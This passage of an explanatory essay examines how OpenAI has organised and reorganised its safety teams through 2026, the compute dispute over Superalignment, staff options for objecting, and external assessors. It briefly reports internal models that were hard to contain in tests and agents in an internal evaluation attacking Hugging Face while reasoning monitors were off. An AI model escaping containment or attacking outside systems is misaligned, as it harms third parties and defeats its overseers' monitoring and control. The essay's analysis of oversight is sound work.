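| October 2024 | It disbands AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI |
| February 2026 | It disbands a small Mission Alignment team |
| July 2026 | It puts all safety teams under an executive who also leads research |
| August 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, which the company denies |

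Superalignment had advantages that most safety teams lack. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company publicly promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never received anything close to 20%, though OpenAI could have argued that three of the four years remained. The promise gave the team no authority over any particular chips, so it had to request them and someone else could refuse.

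In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

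The dispute over Preparedness followed a month later. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the Financial Times' report that OpenAI had closed the team and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

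Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they dispute whether these leaders still form a team. That matters because in the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI made Preparedness responsible for combining research, tests and forecasts into regular reports for the Safety Advisory Group. If three specialists each report on their own subject, somebody still has to notice when a model is slightly worrying in all three. Jain could do this herself, but she also has to run the rest of safety.

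A cybersecurity specialist who wants to stop a release now has Jain, Glaese and presumably Chen between herself and Altman. Chen also ranks OpenAI's research projects for compute, so he would be passing on her warning while being responsible for producing better models. He might still pass it on, but she may well wonder how raising it would affect her career.

### What can worried staff do?

Any OpenAI employee can report a possible breach of the Preparedness Framework and ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic (2026) publishes a policy on reporting breaches that also covers retaliation. Staff can therefore raise an objection, but someone else decides what to do about it.

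Some have resigned instead. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of how the company justifies a release, but when he left, the company lost someone who could have refused to put his name to a bad report. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that month, which may have made others less willing to object.

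Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

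"Many" could mean 50 people or 2,000, so we can't easily tell how widespread the fear is. But Anthropic's reply raises a serious problem for release procedures in general. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation. If labs keep their strongest models to themselves, a committee that can only block releases will be less and less relevant to the main risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to some internal work, but the company's newer legal framework mostly covers released models.

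Staff have more power together than these procedures give them individually. In 2023 about 700 of them forced the board to reinstate Altman within five days. If a similar proportion refused to work on a release, it would be very hard for Altman to go ahead. But in 2023 staff had reason to back Altman out of loyalty and to protect their jobs and shares. A refusal over safety would put their shares at risk shortly before a stock-market listing, and several thousand people would have to organise it without an offer like Microsoft's to hire them all.

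### Should safety teams be separate from research?

The argument for a separate team is that people find it hard to block their own boss's project, and a team that reports to someone else can be blunter. If Glaese's success depends on releasing better models on time, the safety staff under her have a reason to describe a problem as manageable.

But a separate team can speak bluntly and still achieve nothing. It needs chips, access to models and early notice of researchers' plans, and the research side controls all three. Researchers may see the team as an obstacle and call it in at the end, when a delay is most disruptive. Leike's complaints are often cited here, but they don't fit perfectly because Superalignment was a research team led by the chief scientist, with no role in approving releases. Its fate shows that a safety team can run short of chips even inside research.

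Merging the teams solves some of these problems. Glaese can move people and chips to safety work without asking another executive. Her safety staff can also change how a model learns, not just inspect the finished model. The Hugging Face attack also supports merging, because OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors for models' written reasoning weren't running on the evaluations involved. A safety researcher working with that team every day might have asked why not. As more of the danger arises during training, a reviewer who sees only the finished model will often be too late.

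Suppose a separate team finds 60% of serious problems and reports all of them, while a merged team finds 80% and reports three quarters of those. Decision-makers hear about 60% of the problems either way. The merged team does better only if its members feel free to report more than three quarters of what they find. The dismissals and Robinson's resignation are therefore more worrying at OpenAI than they would be at a lab with a separate safety team, because a merged team depends heavily on people's willingness to speak up.

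A lab can use different arrangements for different parts of its safety work. Making a model safer is mostly research and engineering, and is probably done better within the research teams. Judging whether it is safe enough is more like an audit, and should be done by people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. OpenAI's advisory group and board committee partly provide this separation, but the chief executive appoints the group and the committee appears to have no staff. Giving Kolter five or ten full-time investigators, whom he could hire and only he could dismiss, would cost very little compared with OpenAI's research budget.

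OpenAI has moved some way towards outside checks. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work on site in a secure environment and can talk to employees, under agreed rules for settling disputes and publishing results. Their own organisations pay them, so they have less to fear from an awkward finding than Jain's staff do, but they are still there at OpenAI's invitation. Sending their findings directly to Kolter's committee would at least give it information that doesn't pass through the people who want to release the model.
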